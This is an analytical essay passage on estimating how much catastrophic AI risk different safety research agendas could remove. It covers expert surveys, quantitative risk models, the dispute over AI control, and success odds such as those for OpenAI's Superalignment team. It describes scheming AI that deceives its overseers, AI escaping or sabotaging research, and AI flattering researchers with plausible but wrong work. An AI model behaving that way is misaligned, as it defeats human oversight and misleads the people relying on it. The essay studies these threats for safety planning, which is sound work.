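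The answers are six years old, and the list of threats looks dated. It has no separate entry for a small group that uses obedient AI to seize power permanently, which would presumably have come under misuse. In February 2026, AI safety leaders wanted more work on that threat than on any other. These were the 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk whose median estimate of total risk was 25%. They rated whether the community should put more or less into several problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Attendees who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. When 58 of the attendees chose up to three sub-fields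 that most deserved significant extra resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen.

These leaders were answering a question about marginal resources, so their answers don't show that they think misaligned AI is a small part of the risk. A person can think a threat is the largest of all and still want to move money away from it because so many people already work on it. One respondent said that the answers mainly reflected which problems seemed neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, which is a judgement about the counterfactual share and has little to do with s.

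One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, and had encouraged them to read memos that promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority. An organiser replied that attendees had voted up many of those memos, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading any. The critic also thought the question was unclear. Some people may have wanted more money for everything, while others were dividing a fixed budget and had to mark something down. If people were dividing a fixed budget, a score slightly below zero for misaligned AI is not surprising.

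The survey can still affect the funder's choice. If she comes to agree that a permanent human dictatorship is likely even with perfectly aligned AI, the removable share falls for every agenda that deals only with misaligned AI. But she would have to estimate the probability herself, because the attendees gave only a rating.

### Building a model of each threat

Analysts in other dangerous industries usually break each accident into steps, put a number on every step, and recalculate the total with one step or route removed, rather than asking people to divide up the risk directly. At SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They estimate how often someone sets off a chain of events, how likely the whole chain is to be completed, and how much harm follows.

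The steps combine in a few ways. If an attacker needs every step to succeed, the model multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>1</sub>)(1 − P<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − P<sub>K</sub>)

which is the same calculation as the one for total risk from independent threats. Murray and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can get into a computer system by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and who then has to run malicious code. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the trick works 60% of the time, the flaw 50% and the code 50%. The attacker gets in 80% of the time and succeeds overall 40% of the time. Training employees until the trick never works would bring success down to 25%, a removable share of 37.5%. Fixing the flaw would bring it down to 30%, a removable share of 25%.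 Stopping the code would remove everything. The three shares sum to 162.5%, and the most valuable thing to fix is the step that every route has to pass through.

An attacker may also have to commit to one route, because trying a second one would risk exposure. Murray and colleagues treat this case separately. Suppose every attacker chooses the trick, which works 60% of the time, but would switch to the software flaw, which works 50% of the time, if the trick stopped working. Removing the trick then lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%, so the true removable share is one sixth. Records of past attacks would suggest that removing the trick removes the entire danger, because every recorded attack used it. The definition of s holds the other threats fixed, so it doesn't account for intelligent attackers switching routes.

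Experts supply most of the numbers in such a model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that there are too few historical precedents to get them another way, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates for power plants. In the SaferAI method, experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers, then revise them. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the threat in question.

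As one check on this process, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review. They had secretly falsified three of them, along with the reasoning behind them, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was only one person, in a field with many real attacks to learn from, and nobody has comparable experience of AI takeovers.

The fullest application so far, also in cybersecurity, is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which built nine models of cyberattacks. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part, estimating how much AI would help attackers in one of the models, which concerned ransomware. To cover the other models at reasonable cost, the team had a language model play five experts. For ransomware, the language model's estimates of probabilities were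 on average within 6% of the human experts' estimates. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times higher than the language model's.

A disagreement that large would exceed most differences between threats. If humans estimated the harm from one threat and a language model estimated the harm from another, the resulting shares might mostly reflect who made each estimate. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected harm, but the team advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

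Their results also don't show what share of existential risk could be removed. They measure harm in dollars a year, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues found that they could not estimate the total risk needed to calculate a share, because credible scenarios required so much detail. The models can still show which step in a given scenario matters most. Their designers think the method would also suit loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

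They also made two simplifications that raise a removable share. They left out the usual catch-all term for routes nobody has thought of, and they assumed that alternative routes are independent. In the invented example, an overlooked route that works 20% of the time would raise the attacker's chance of getting in from 80% to 84% and cut the trick's removable share from 37.5% to about 29%. Overlooked routes could matter more for existential risk, since the researchers surveyed in 2020 put a median of 20% on scenarios outside the list. And if several routes tend to succeed in the same circumstances, closing one reduces the risk by less than the model predicts.

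*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants doubted expert estimates would work well for AI risk, because few people understand both AI development and the relevant dangers, and because the procedures are expensive. The participants thought using language models to play the experts was promising, but noted that researchers have mostly validated this approach on clearer questions.

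One response to such uncertain inputs is to ask for less precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. These bands don't claim more precision than anyone has, and they may be enough to show a developer that a risk is unacceptable, but they are less useful for estimating shares. Suppose two independent threats both fall in a band from 1% to 10%. The agenda's removable share is 8% if its threat is at the bottom of the band and the other is at the top, and 91% if the positions are reversed.

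### The dispute over scheming

Since January 2025, researchers have argued about whether AI control addresses a large enough share of catastrophic risk. This agenda aims to keep powerful AI systems from causing disaster even if they are trying to. Its main target is scheming, in which an AI with goals of its own deliberately deceives the people in charge of it. John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) argued that scheming by early advanced AI is only a small part of existential risk, so preventing it would leave most of the danger in place.

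Wentworth distinguishes early AI, which is about as capable as people and can greatly speed up research, from the superintelligence that developers build later. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless someone first solves some hard technical problems. Supporters of control hope that early AI will help solve them. In the scenario Wentworth considers most typical, nobody schemes, but early AI produces research that looks plausible and is wrong. The AI company's alignment team can't tell, because the only real test is to build a superintelligence, so the company goes ahead with a solution that doesn't work.

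He listed several variations. The company may never ask its AI for help with alignment, or may ask only for show. A large organisation may water down a good solution before using it. The AI may flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. Someone may check that the AI isn't scheming and wrongly conclude that its work is sound. He thought these stories together account for far more of the risk than early scheming does. Many researchers put the probability of doom between 2% and 20%, he said, because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He found that range sensible for early scheming alone.

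Wentworth's case is stronger for removable shares than for attributed ones. Suppose, as in the third row of the first table above, that early scheming has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't, superintelligence has a 90% chance. Early scheming comes first, so 10 of the 91 points of total risk are attributed to it, a share of 11%. But in nine out of ten of those cases superintelligence would have caused a catastrophe anyway, so eliminating early scheming removes only 1 point, a removable share of 1.1%.

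Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, replied that Wentworth had described its limitations reasonably well. He was unconvinced that control should get less than, say, 20% of total safety research effort. He thought it was robustly good to stop early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale. He acknowledged that he had never justified a number for control's importance in detail, partly because he thought the case was intuitive and partly because the calculation would be complicated. For instance, it would have to cover whether escaped AI systems might force developers to build an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise have held back.

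If early scheming makes the later danger worse, as in that example, removing it also removes some of the risk from superintelligence, and 1.1% is too low an estimate of s. Shlegeris also defined the threat more broadly than Wentworth did, which makes its share of the risk larger. He counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, and expected control to help somewhat with moderately superhuman systems.

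Other commenters suggested ways the two dangers might be linked. One worried that preventing small disasters from early AI would also prevent the alarm that might have made people careful in time, so the agenda would be worth less than it seems and could even do harm. A defender of control replied that the same objection applies to alignment research, and that control might catch an AI doing something bad. A year later, another commenter thought Wentworth had given too little weight to the possibility that AI systems short of superintelligence would produce convincing evidence of the danger, and that developers would then slow down. Control would help a little with this by making it easier to run the relevant experiments on such systems.

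One critic objected that the problems on Wentworth's list are not specific to control. The critic argued that no technical agenda can help if company leaders are reckless or ignore their own researchers, and that every technical agenda suffers if alignment researchers are bad at checking their work. Wentworth replied that a deep technical understanding makes it much easier for organisations to act sensibly, as in electrical engineering, but agreed that several other areas of safety research shared control's weakness to some extent.

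The arithmetic partly supports the critic. Suppose reckless leadership is an independent threat with probability q<sub>C</sub>. Removing early scheming or the later technical failure then reduces catastrophic risk by (1 − q<sub>C</sub>) times as much as it otherwise would. Both agendas lose value in the same proportion, so a threat that no research can reduce is a reason to be more pessimistic about all agendas, but it doesn't change their ranking. If some other agenda could prevent plausible but wrong research, however, the size of that threat determines which agenda should come first.

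About eight months after the original exchange, Wentworth wrote that he had not answered Shlegeris's reply because it did not address the core of his argument. Wentworth expected early scheming to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite. Wentworth said they had found the crux but hadn't debated it, and he was content to leave it there. The exchange also left open how a threat's share of the research effort, which Shlegeris was defending, relates to its share of the risk, which Wentworth was disputing. A funder could reasonably put 20% of her money into a threat with a 1% removable share if that threat were much cheaper to deal with.

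### Two phases in numbers

One commenter on Wentworth's post put numbers on his argument. Humanity has to survive an early phase with a 10% risk of catastrophe, then a late phase with superintelligence and a 99% risk. The chance of surviving both is 90% × 1% = 0.9%.

The commenter supposed that a billion dollars spent on control would cut the early risk from 10% to 5%, and that a billion spent on aligning superintelligence would cut the late risk from 99% to 98%. Although the first cut is five percentage points and the second is one, each roughly doubles the odds of surviving its phase, from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1 in the early phase and from 1 to 99 up to 2 to 98 in the late one. The commenter assumed that the two fields are equally neglected and equally easy to make progress in.

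Spending on control raises the overall chance of survival to 95% × 1% = 0.95%, a gain of 0.05 points or 500 microdooms. Spending on the late phase raises it to 90% × 2% = 1.8%, a gain of 0.9 points or 9,000 microdooms. The commenter concluded that both were excellent uses of money, so the model was not an argument against control. That may be right if the money would otherwise go to something unrelated to AI. But a funder who can afford only one of the two gains 18 times as much from the late phase, which is close to Wentworth's argument.

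The result depends heavily on the 99% risk in the late phase. If that risk were 10%, the same as in the early phase, the chance of surviving both phases would start at 90% × 90% = 81%. If the same spending could cut either risk to 5%, both options would raise that chance to 95% × 90% = 85.5% and be equally good. The table adds a middle case, in which doubling the odds of survival cuts a late risk of 50% to 33%.

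| Late risk, and what spending cuts it to | Survival without spending | Survival if the money goes to the early phase | Survival if the money goes to the late phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% to 33% | 45% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 10% to 5% | 81% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

In every row, the same work on the early phase cuts the early risk from 10% to 5%. This averts 500 microdooms in the top row but 45,000 in the bottom row, because most of the worlds it saves in the bottom row also survive the later phase.

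Changing the early risk has a smaller effect. Suppose it is 20%, the top of the range Wentworth called sensible, and that spending again doubles the odds of survival, which cuts the early risk to about 11%. With the late risk at 99%, spending on the late phase still raises the overall chance of survival about nine times as much. People who argue about whether early AI will scheme may therefore disagree about what to fund mainly because they have different expectations of superintelligence.

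The assumption that a billion dollars buys equal progress in both phases is harder to defend. Shlegeris and his colleagues think that companies could control early AI without fundamental research breakthroughs. Wentworth says that nobody has any idea how to solve the technical problems of superintelligence, and that they seem pretty hard. If both are right, money probably buys much less progress in the late phase. With the late risk at 99%, the two options would be equally good if a billion dollars cut it only to about 98.94%.

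## Modelling the chance that a research programme succeeds

Nobody knows how hard it is to align superintelligence, so nobody knows how much progress a billion dollars would buy. An estimator still has to choose a probability of success, p. She first has to define what the research programme aims to achieve. She can then estimate p from how much effort the problem might need and how much people will put in before the AI systems that the research targets arrive.

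### What counts as success

Researchers may be aiming for a full solution to the alignment problem, a vetted procedure for one part of it, or a partial result that is useful on its own. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describes a full solution as building superintelligent AI agents that don't go rogue and gaining access to their main benefits. This doesn't require that the agents share all human values or that people control them forever. Carlsmith also distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, for instance by never building such agents.

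Most agendas aim at less. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal on four components:

- Outer alignment: the training objective rewards the right behaviour.
- Inner alignment: the trained model really pursues that objective.
- Training competitiveness: training costs little more than it does for rival methods.
- Performance competitiveness: the finished system is about as capable as its rivals.

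A team can fully reach its aim and still supply only one part of a complete alignment method. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of producing a vetted procedure for inner alignment, which is useless unless somebody else solves the rest of the problem. There is a 20% chance that somebody does, and the complete method would remove 90% of the risk. If success means producing the procedure, the probability of success p is 10%, and the expected fraction of the risk removed f is 20% × 90% = 18%. If success means a complete method, p is 10% × 20% = 2% and f is 90%. Multiplying p by f gives 1.8% under either definition. But a funder who takes the 10% from a researcher who meant the procedure, and the 90% from one who meant the complete method, gets 9%, which is five times too high.

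A negative result can also count as success. One researcher on the brain-inspired agenda would be satisfied with either a training plan that lets programmers reliably set the AI's motivation or a demonstration that no such plan is possible. The latter would be a reason to discourage people from building this kind of AI. It helps only if developers are persuaded, so it needs a separate term in the sum, with its own adoption probability.

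### Problems of unknown difficulty

Once the aim is fixed, the estimator can ask how much work it will take. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, the amount of effort needed to solve it completely, and that any less effort achieves nothing. As a rough test, he treats a problem as being of unknown difficulty if, for any X, you would put a probability of no more than 30% on D lying between X and 10X.

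For such a problem he spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude. If D could be anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, each of the four tenfold ranges gets 25%, so D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 10,000 and 100,000. The chance that D lies between any two values u and v is then the share of the whole logarithmic range that they cover:

ln(v/u) / ln(D<sub>max</sub>/D<sub>min</sub>)

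Now suppose people have spent E researcher-years without success. D must be larger than E, so the estimator discards everything below E and scales up the rest until it sums to 100%. This makes E the new lower limit. Doubling the total effort covers the range from E to 2E, so the chance that the next doubling solves the problem is

ln(2E/E) / ln(D<sub>max</sub>/E) = ln 2 / ln(D<sub>max</sub>/E)

With E = 1,000 and D<sub>max</sub> = 100,000, this is 0.69/4.61, or about 15%.

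The formula assumes that some amount of effort is enough for the programme to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that no amount is enough, the estimate halves to about 7.5%. The table shows both cases for different values of D<sub>max</sub>.

| Largest plausible difficulty, in researcher-years | Chance that the next 1,000 solve the problem | The same, if there is an even chance that no effort suffices |
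|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 5% |

The even chance that the problem is impossible must be the estimator's current belief, held after the first 1,000 researcher-years have failed. If she held that belief before anyone started, the failure should have made her more pessimistic. With D originally between 10 and 100,000, the first 1,000 researcher-years had a 50% chance of solving a solvable problem. Their failure raises the probability of impossibility from one half to two thirds, and doubling the total to 2,000 researcher-years then has only a 5% chance of solving the problem.

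Some research aims are more likely to be impossible than others. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can give general guarantees of alignment, partly because human intentions can be ambiguous even when a system is in use, and partly because judging an AI by its consequences would take an impossibly accurate model of the world. Someone who accepts this argument should set p near zero for an agenda that seeks a general guarantee. The argument is a much weaker objection to an agenda that seeks a tested procedure for one kind of system.

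Returns to effort diminish logarithmically here, as in Hazem's career model, so each doubling of effort adds the same gain. In the example, the first extra researcher-year has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of solving the problem. Estimated before any of the extra work is done, the last one in the doubling has half that chance.

Using the model also avoids relying on a single best guess. If the funder assumed that the problem takes 1,500 researcher-years, another 1,000 would look certain to solve it, but they would look worthless if she assumed 10,000.

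### When the even spread fails

Sometimes people know more than the model allows for. Suppose a method needs one insight of unknown difficulty and then 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing. Success is impossible before 1,000 researcher-years, but may be quite likely soon afterwards if the insight is easy. Or a slow method might be certain to work, such as having people inspect every part of an AI model by hand for 100,000 researcher-years. Much of the probability then belongs at 100,000, and the rest, which is the chance of finding a shortcut, is spread over smaller values.

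People can also see that a solution isn't close. Nobody thinks that spending another $100 will give us fusion power today, but the formula assigns it a small chance. And we may learn little about the remaining sub-problems from solving the first few, because one sub-problem can contain nearly all the difficulty.

Because of the upper limit, each failure raises the estimated chance that the next doubling will succeed, which will strike many people as backwards. If the next doubling fails, the formula gives the one after it an 18% chance, then 22%, and so on until success is certain at D<sub>max</sub>. A Pareto distribution avoids this because it has no upper limit and gives every doubling the same chance. But it needs a parameter for how quickly the probability falls away, and Cotton-Barratt thought people would find it easier to guess a largest plausible difficulty.

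He also assumed that people would recognise success. This is reasonable for fusion, but Wentworth's main worry about AI-assisted alignment research was that a wrong solution would look right. If a team announces a solution and nobody can check it, the estimator can't tell whether effort has passed D. Her p should be the chance of finding a solution that works, which may be much lower than the chance of finding one that people believe in.

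An all-or-nothing threshold is also a poor model for a programme that hopes to produce many separate useful results. For such programmes, Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", in which each doubling of a field's total effort yields about the same number of further results. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred something similar in 1978, because first-rate scientific discoveries were arriving at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern, though perhaps not only because researchers made the easy discoveries first.

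The logarithmic law is least reliable for young fields. One study found that the number of first-rate contributors grows logarithmically with the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in new ones. If results in alignment research grow with the square root of effort, doubling the effort raises total results by about 41%, whatever the field's current size.

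### The race against advanced AI

A team that is sure to succeed eventually can still have a low p if the AI is likely to arrive first. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* models this as a race, in most detail for iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). IDA is a plan for training a series of AI systems. A person works with many copies of one system, forming a more capable team, and the next system learns to do what that team does. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) compares this to a program that plays Go. The program searches ahead to find better moves than it would pick at a glance (amplification), then trains on the resulting games to pick better moves at a glance (distillation).

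In the MTAIR model, IDA research succeeds only if all of these are true:

1. It produces useful results before advanced AI arrives. The date when the research is finished depends on investment and luck. An alarming event that convinces people that advanced AI is near can speed it up.
2. IDA is competitive. It isn't prohibitively expensive to train, the finished system keeps up with its rivals in use, and teams of aligned agents can go on becoming more capable without limit.
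3. Every model that does as well as possible on the training objective at least tries to do what its overseer wants.

Suppose, using invented conditional probabilities, that the research has a 40% chance of being in time, the method has an 80% chance of achieving each of the three kinds of competitiveness, and the training objective has a 60% chance of being right. Then p is 0.4 × 0.8³ × 0.6, or about 12%. Competitiveness also affects whether developers adopt a method, so anyone who includes it in p has to leave it out of the adoption probability.

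The modellers defined success as a clear, vetted procedure for aligning the intentions of an actual advanced AI. They acknowledged that IDA seems to address outer alignment but not necessarily inner alignment, and that they didn't know how a partial solution would fit into a full one. They also had no good way to credit research that misses its aim but yields useful insights or helps another agenda. They were especially unsure how to estimate how long an agenda would take.

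Interpretability fitted the model badly because the model mostly gave each agenda its own path to success, while interpretability can contribute to many other agendas. Several of Hubinger's eleven proposals include it, for example. So the funder can use the race to structure her estimate for a self-contained agenda like IDA, but for her interpretability team she would have to estimate several linked races at once.

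Some people doubt that alignment research has an end point. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI modelled a continuing contest between AI labour that improves people's oversight of the next generation of systems and AI labour that undermines it. In the central estimate, the share of AI labour that undermines oversight settles at about 25%. Detecting and repairing bad behaviour three to six times as effectively would bring it just under 10%. Several important inputs rest on weak evidence, and the model doesn't estimate any programme's chance of achieving such an improvement. But if oversight is a contest of this kind, a programme should be judged by whether it works well enough for long enough, rather than by whether it meets a single deadline.

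### A specimen agenda with two forecasts

The MTAIR modellers wrote a description of an imaginary agenda to show what they wanted researchers to tell them. The agenda aims to find a procedure for dealing with AI systems that only pretend to be aligned, and it relies on other people to solve outer alignment. Its fictional researchers give it a 5% chance of producing a viable procedure within 5 years and a 10% chance within 20, or 20% and 30% with additional resources. They divide the chance of failure equally among theoretical obstacles, project management and external factors, so an estimate that considered only the difficulty of the problem would leave out two thirds of that chance.

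The funder can combine these figures with a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose the years are counted from 2026 and, for simplicity, AI arrives in either 2031 or 2046. A short forecast assigns an 80% probability to 2031, and a long one assigns 80% to 2046. With current resources, the short forecast gives p = 80% × 5% + 20% × 10% = 6%.

| Forecast | p with current resources | p with additional resources |
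|---|---|---|
| Short (80% on 2031, 20% on 2046) | 6% | 22% |
| Long (20% on 2031, 80% on 2046) | 9% | 28% |

Switching forecasts changes p by a factor of 1.5 at most. The additional resources more than triple p, so their cost matters a great deal, but the specimen leaves it blank.

Under Cotton-Barratt's model, they might cost a lot. The figures for current resources fit the model exactly if each year's work equals 40% of everything done before 2026. Five years of work then triple the total effort, and twenty years multiply it by nine, which is two triplings and so gives twice the chance. Each tripling adds five percentage points. Reaching 20% within five years would take four triplings, or 81 times the original total, and the team would have to do 40 times as much work every year. The imaginary authors may have a reason to expect money to help more than this, such as an expensive experiment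 that they can't run today. Otherwise their 20% looks much too optimistic.

The same curve gives estimates for dates the specimen doesn't cover. For example, if advanced AI arrives in 2029, p is about 3.6% with current resources.

Calendar years may be a poor measure of effort, though, if AI systems start to do much of the research. Suppose AI arrives in 2031 and, during the year before, AI assistants raise the agenda's output to ten times its current level. Then p rises from 5% to 8.6%.

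This benefit depends on how long the assistants are available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if racing makes AI advance twice as fast, each generation is replaced twice as soon, and safety researchers get half as much use out of it. If the last year shrinks to six months, p is 6.9%. Competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities, which would lower p further. A model that picks the date of the research and the date of AI's arrival separately leaves out this effect, so its p is too high in the worlds where AI arrives quickly.

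### Finding out early that an approach fails

The order in which a team does its work can also change its chance of beating the deadline. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) considers projects with several steps that all have to work. He used to start with the easiest steps, and often had to scrap the whole plan because of an obstacle he found when he reached the hard part. He now recommends starting with the steps that are most informative for the time they take, which means steps that are quick and likely to fail.

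One way to rank them is by failure rate. If a step takes time T and has a probability q of success, and failure is equally likely to show up at any moment, its failure rate is

ln(1/q) / T

In Steinhardt's example, an easy step takes half an hour and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard step takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Their failure rates are 0.21 and 0.23 per hour, so the hard step should come first by a narrow margin. But if failure shows up only at the end of a step, it is better to compare how much time each order saves on average. Doing the easy step first has a 10% chance of saving four hours, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard step first has a 60% chance of saving half an hour, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy step should come first.

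For an alignment team with a deadline, the gain can be much larger. Suppose advanced AI is six years away. Each core idea takes one year to test and has a 20% chance of working. It also needs three years of engineering specific to that idea, which has a 90% chance of success. If the team does the engineering first, it has time for only one idea, and p is 20% × 90% = 18%. If it tests first, it can try up to three ideas and still have three years left for engineering. The chance that at least one idea works is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 49%, so p is 44%.

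Steinhardt says that he made little progress for over a year before he worked this way, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. Other changes contributed too, and this is one person's experience in a field where experiments are quick, whereas many alignment ideas may have no quick test. He suggests temporarily replacing a hard component with a cheat, to see whether the rest would work if that component did. An interpretability team could, for example, train a model to have a known hidden goal, give a monitoring system the correct description of that goal, and check whether the monitor catches the model's bad behaviour. If it doesn't, better interpretability won't make the plan work.

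The 44% estimate depends on the three ideas succeeding or failing independently, which is doubtful when they all address the same problem. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance the problem is too hard for any of them, and that if it isn't, each has an independent 40% chance of working. A single idea still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the three works falls to 39%, and p falls to 35%. That is still nearly twice the value of p from doing the engineering first.

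*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies how to search for a solution when a failure could mean either a bad approach or a hard problem. In Wu's model, an ideal problem-solver who knows the difficulty never returns to an abandoned approach, but one who doesn't know it alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

Suppose, for example, that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each approach has a 50% chance of being sound. A year's work on a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard. After the first approach fails for a year, the probability that it was sound drops from 50% to 33%. A new approach is now more likely to succeed than another year on the first, although its chance of success within a year has dropped from 25% to 22% because the failure makes it more likely that the problem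 is hard.

If the second approach also fails for a year, the probability that the first one was sound rises back to 36%. The second failure makes the problem look harder still, so one unsuccessful year is weaker evidence against an approach. A funder who wrote off an alignment agenda after a few disappointing years should reconsider it if rival agendas also make little progress, even though her estimates for the whole group should have fallen.

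## Evidence about the chance of success

The MTAIR modellers made up the 5% chance of success for their example agenda. A funder assessing a real agenda needs a reason to choose 5% rather than 50%, because the choice changes the agenda's estimated value tenfold. The funder can ask the people who do the research, look at how earlier programmes turned out, or use success rates from fields that have recorded them. It is now also possible to look at how well AI systems do alignment research.

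### What researchers say

People who lead alignment agendas rarely publish their odds of success. Jan Leike came close in 2023, when he and Ilya Sutskever were setting up OpenAI's Superalignment team to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. He told 80,000 Hours that the plan was "pretty likely going to work". Asked for his probability of a very bad outcome from AI, he said his answer would depend more on his mood than on the world, then accepted the interviewer's range of 10% to 90%.

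He was optimistic for three reasons. Judging research is usually easier than producing it, so people could check work they couldn't have done themselves. Language models already knew a lot about what humans care about. And the team only had to align a system about as good as the best human researchers, which would then help align the next one.

A leader's confidence in an agenda is hard to use as evidence because the people most optimistic about an agenda are the most likely to lead it. Suppose ten people consider an agenda with a 10% chance of success, and their estimates range from 2% to 40%. The person who estimates 40% is the most likely to spend years on it, and is also the person the funder will ask. Even if that person answers honestly, the funder will get an estimate four times too high.

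Leaders also have an incentive to believe their agenda will succeed, since their funding and reputation depend on it. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike acknowledged that people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe, and said the team's main responsibility was therefore to convince outsiders. One outsider, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomed the money and attention in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* but couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

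Leaders can also be too pessimistic. Leike once thought an early project on training AI from human preferences would probably fail in the time available, but it worked.

Surveys of the whole field avoid part of the problem, since most respondents are judging other people's work. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* and asked whether they agreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. Respondents generally thought it wasn't, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". They also doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

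Nearly all the respondents had answered a post on the forum LessWrong, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The organisers work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, and they took the result as support for such approaches. The answers are also more than two years old. The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders asked instead where resources should go.

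An answer of "somewhat disagree" limits what a respondent can consistently believe, even though it isn't a probability. An agenda that aims at a complete solution can't be more likely to succeed than the field it belongs to, so someone who gives the field less than an even chance can't give any such agenda 50%. She could give 5% to each of ten, which would make the field's chance about 40% if their outcomes were independent. Agendas with narrower aims could still have a high chance of success.

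An agenda's popularity is weaker evidence of its chances. The researchers in the survey were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test how a model behaves. They were less keen on getting AI to solve alignment, which was the plan behind Superalignment, and least keen on theory. Berg and colleagues suspected that people liked interpretability and evaluations because progress there is tangible and brings prestige.

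The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 were also keen on interpretability and evaluations, along with governance research. But nobody from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the sample lacked some of the field's best-known pessimists.

Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts people will get. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is much easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from it. Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time to iterate. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, fourteen attempts have a 51% chance of producing at least one success. Two people can therefore agree on how hard a single attempt is and still estimate the overall chance of success at 5% and 50%.

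### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years, by July 2027. According to a footnote, a solution would have to include evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, run it at a vast scale, and use it to align more capable systems.

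Leike also gave AXRP two intermediate targets. The team wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would align this automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. It wanted the automated researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026, provided that AI had become capable enough.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year. About six people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised 20% and OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

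The deadline hasn't passed, so the goal could still be met, but few people expect it to be. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, NMorrison's *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (2023), opened on the day OpenAI announced the team. The forecast was 1% in September 2025 and still 1% in June 2026, with 218 forecasters. The question only requires OpenAI to announce success by 30 June 2027, which is easier than convincing the field.

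An estimator in July 2023 could have used Cotton-Barratt's difficulty model to get a lower estimate than "pretty likely". Leike thought OpenAI's commitment might exceed all other investment in alignment combined, so the estimator could have assumed that it would double the field's total effort to date. If the largest plausible difficulty was 100 times that effort, and there was an even chance that no amount of effort would suffice, a doubling had a 7.5% chance of success. If there was also a 70% chance that OpenAI would keep supplying the staff and chips, p was about 5%.

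Two doublings would have raised the chance of success to about 10%. Even someone who was sure that enough effort would solve the problem would have estimated only 10% to 20%. These inputs are guesses, but only very optimistic guesses would have produced an estimate of 50%.

Researchers can easily leave out the 70% when asked about their chances, because they tend to think about the research. But if Fortune's sources are right, a shortage of chips contributed to Superalignment's problems.

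A single failure is weak evidence about how good the original estimate was. Someone who thought a programme was equally likely to have a 5% or a 50% chance of success should put about 66% on the 5% estimate after it fails, because failure was 95% likely under that estimate and 50% likely under the other. They should change their mind about the technical problem even less, because the team lost its resources before it had properly tested the plan.

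### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

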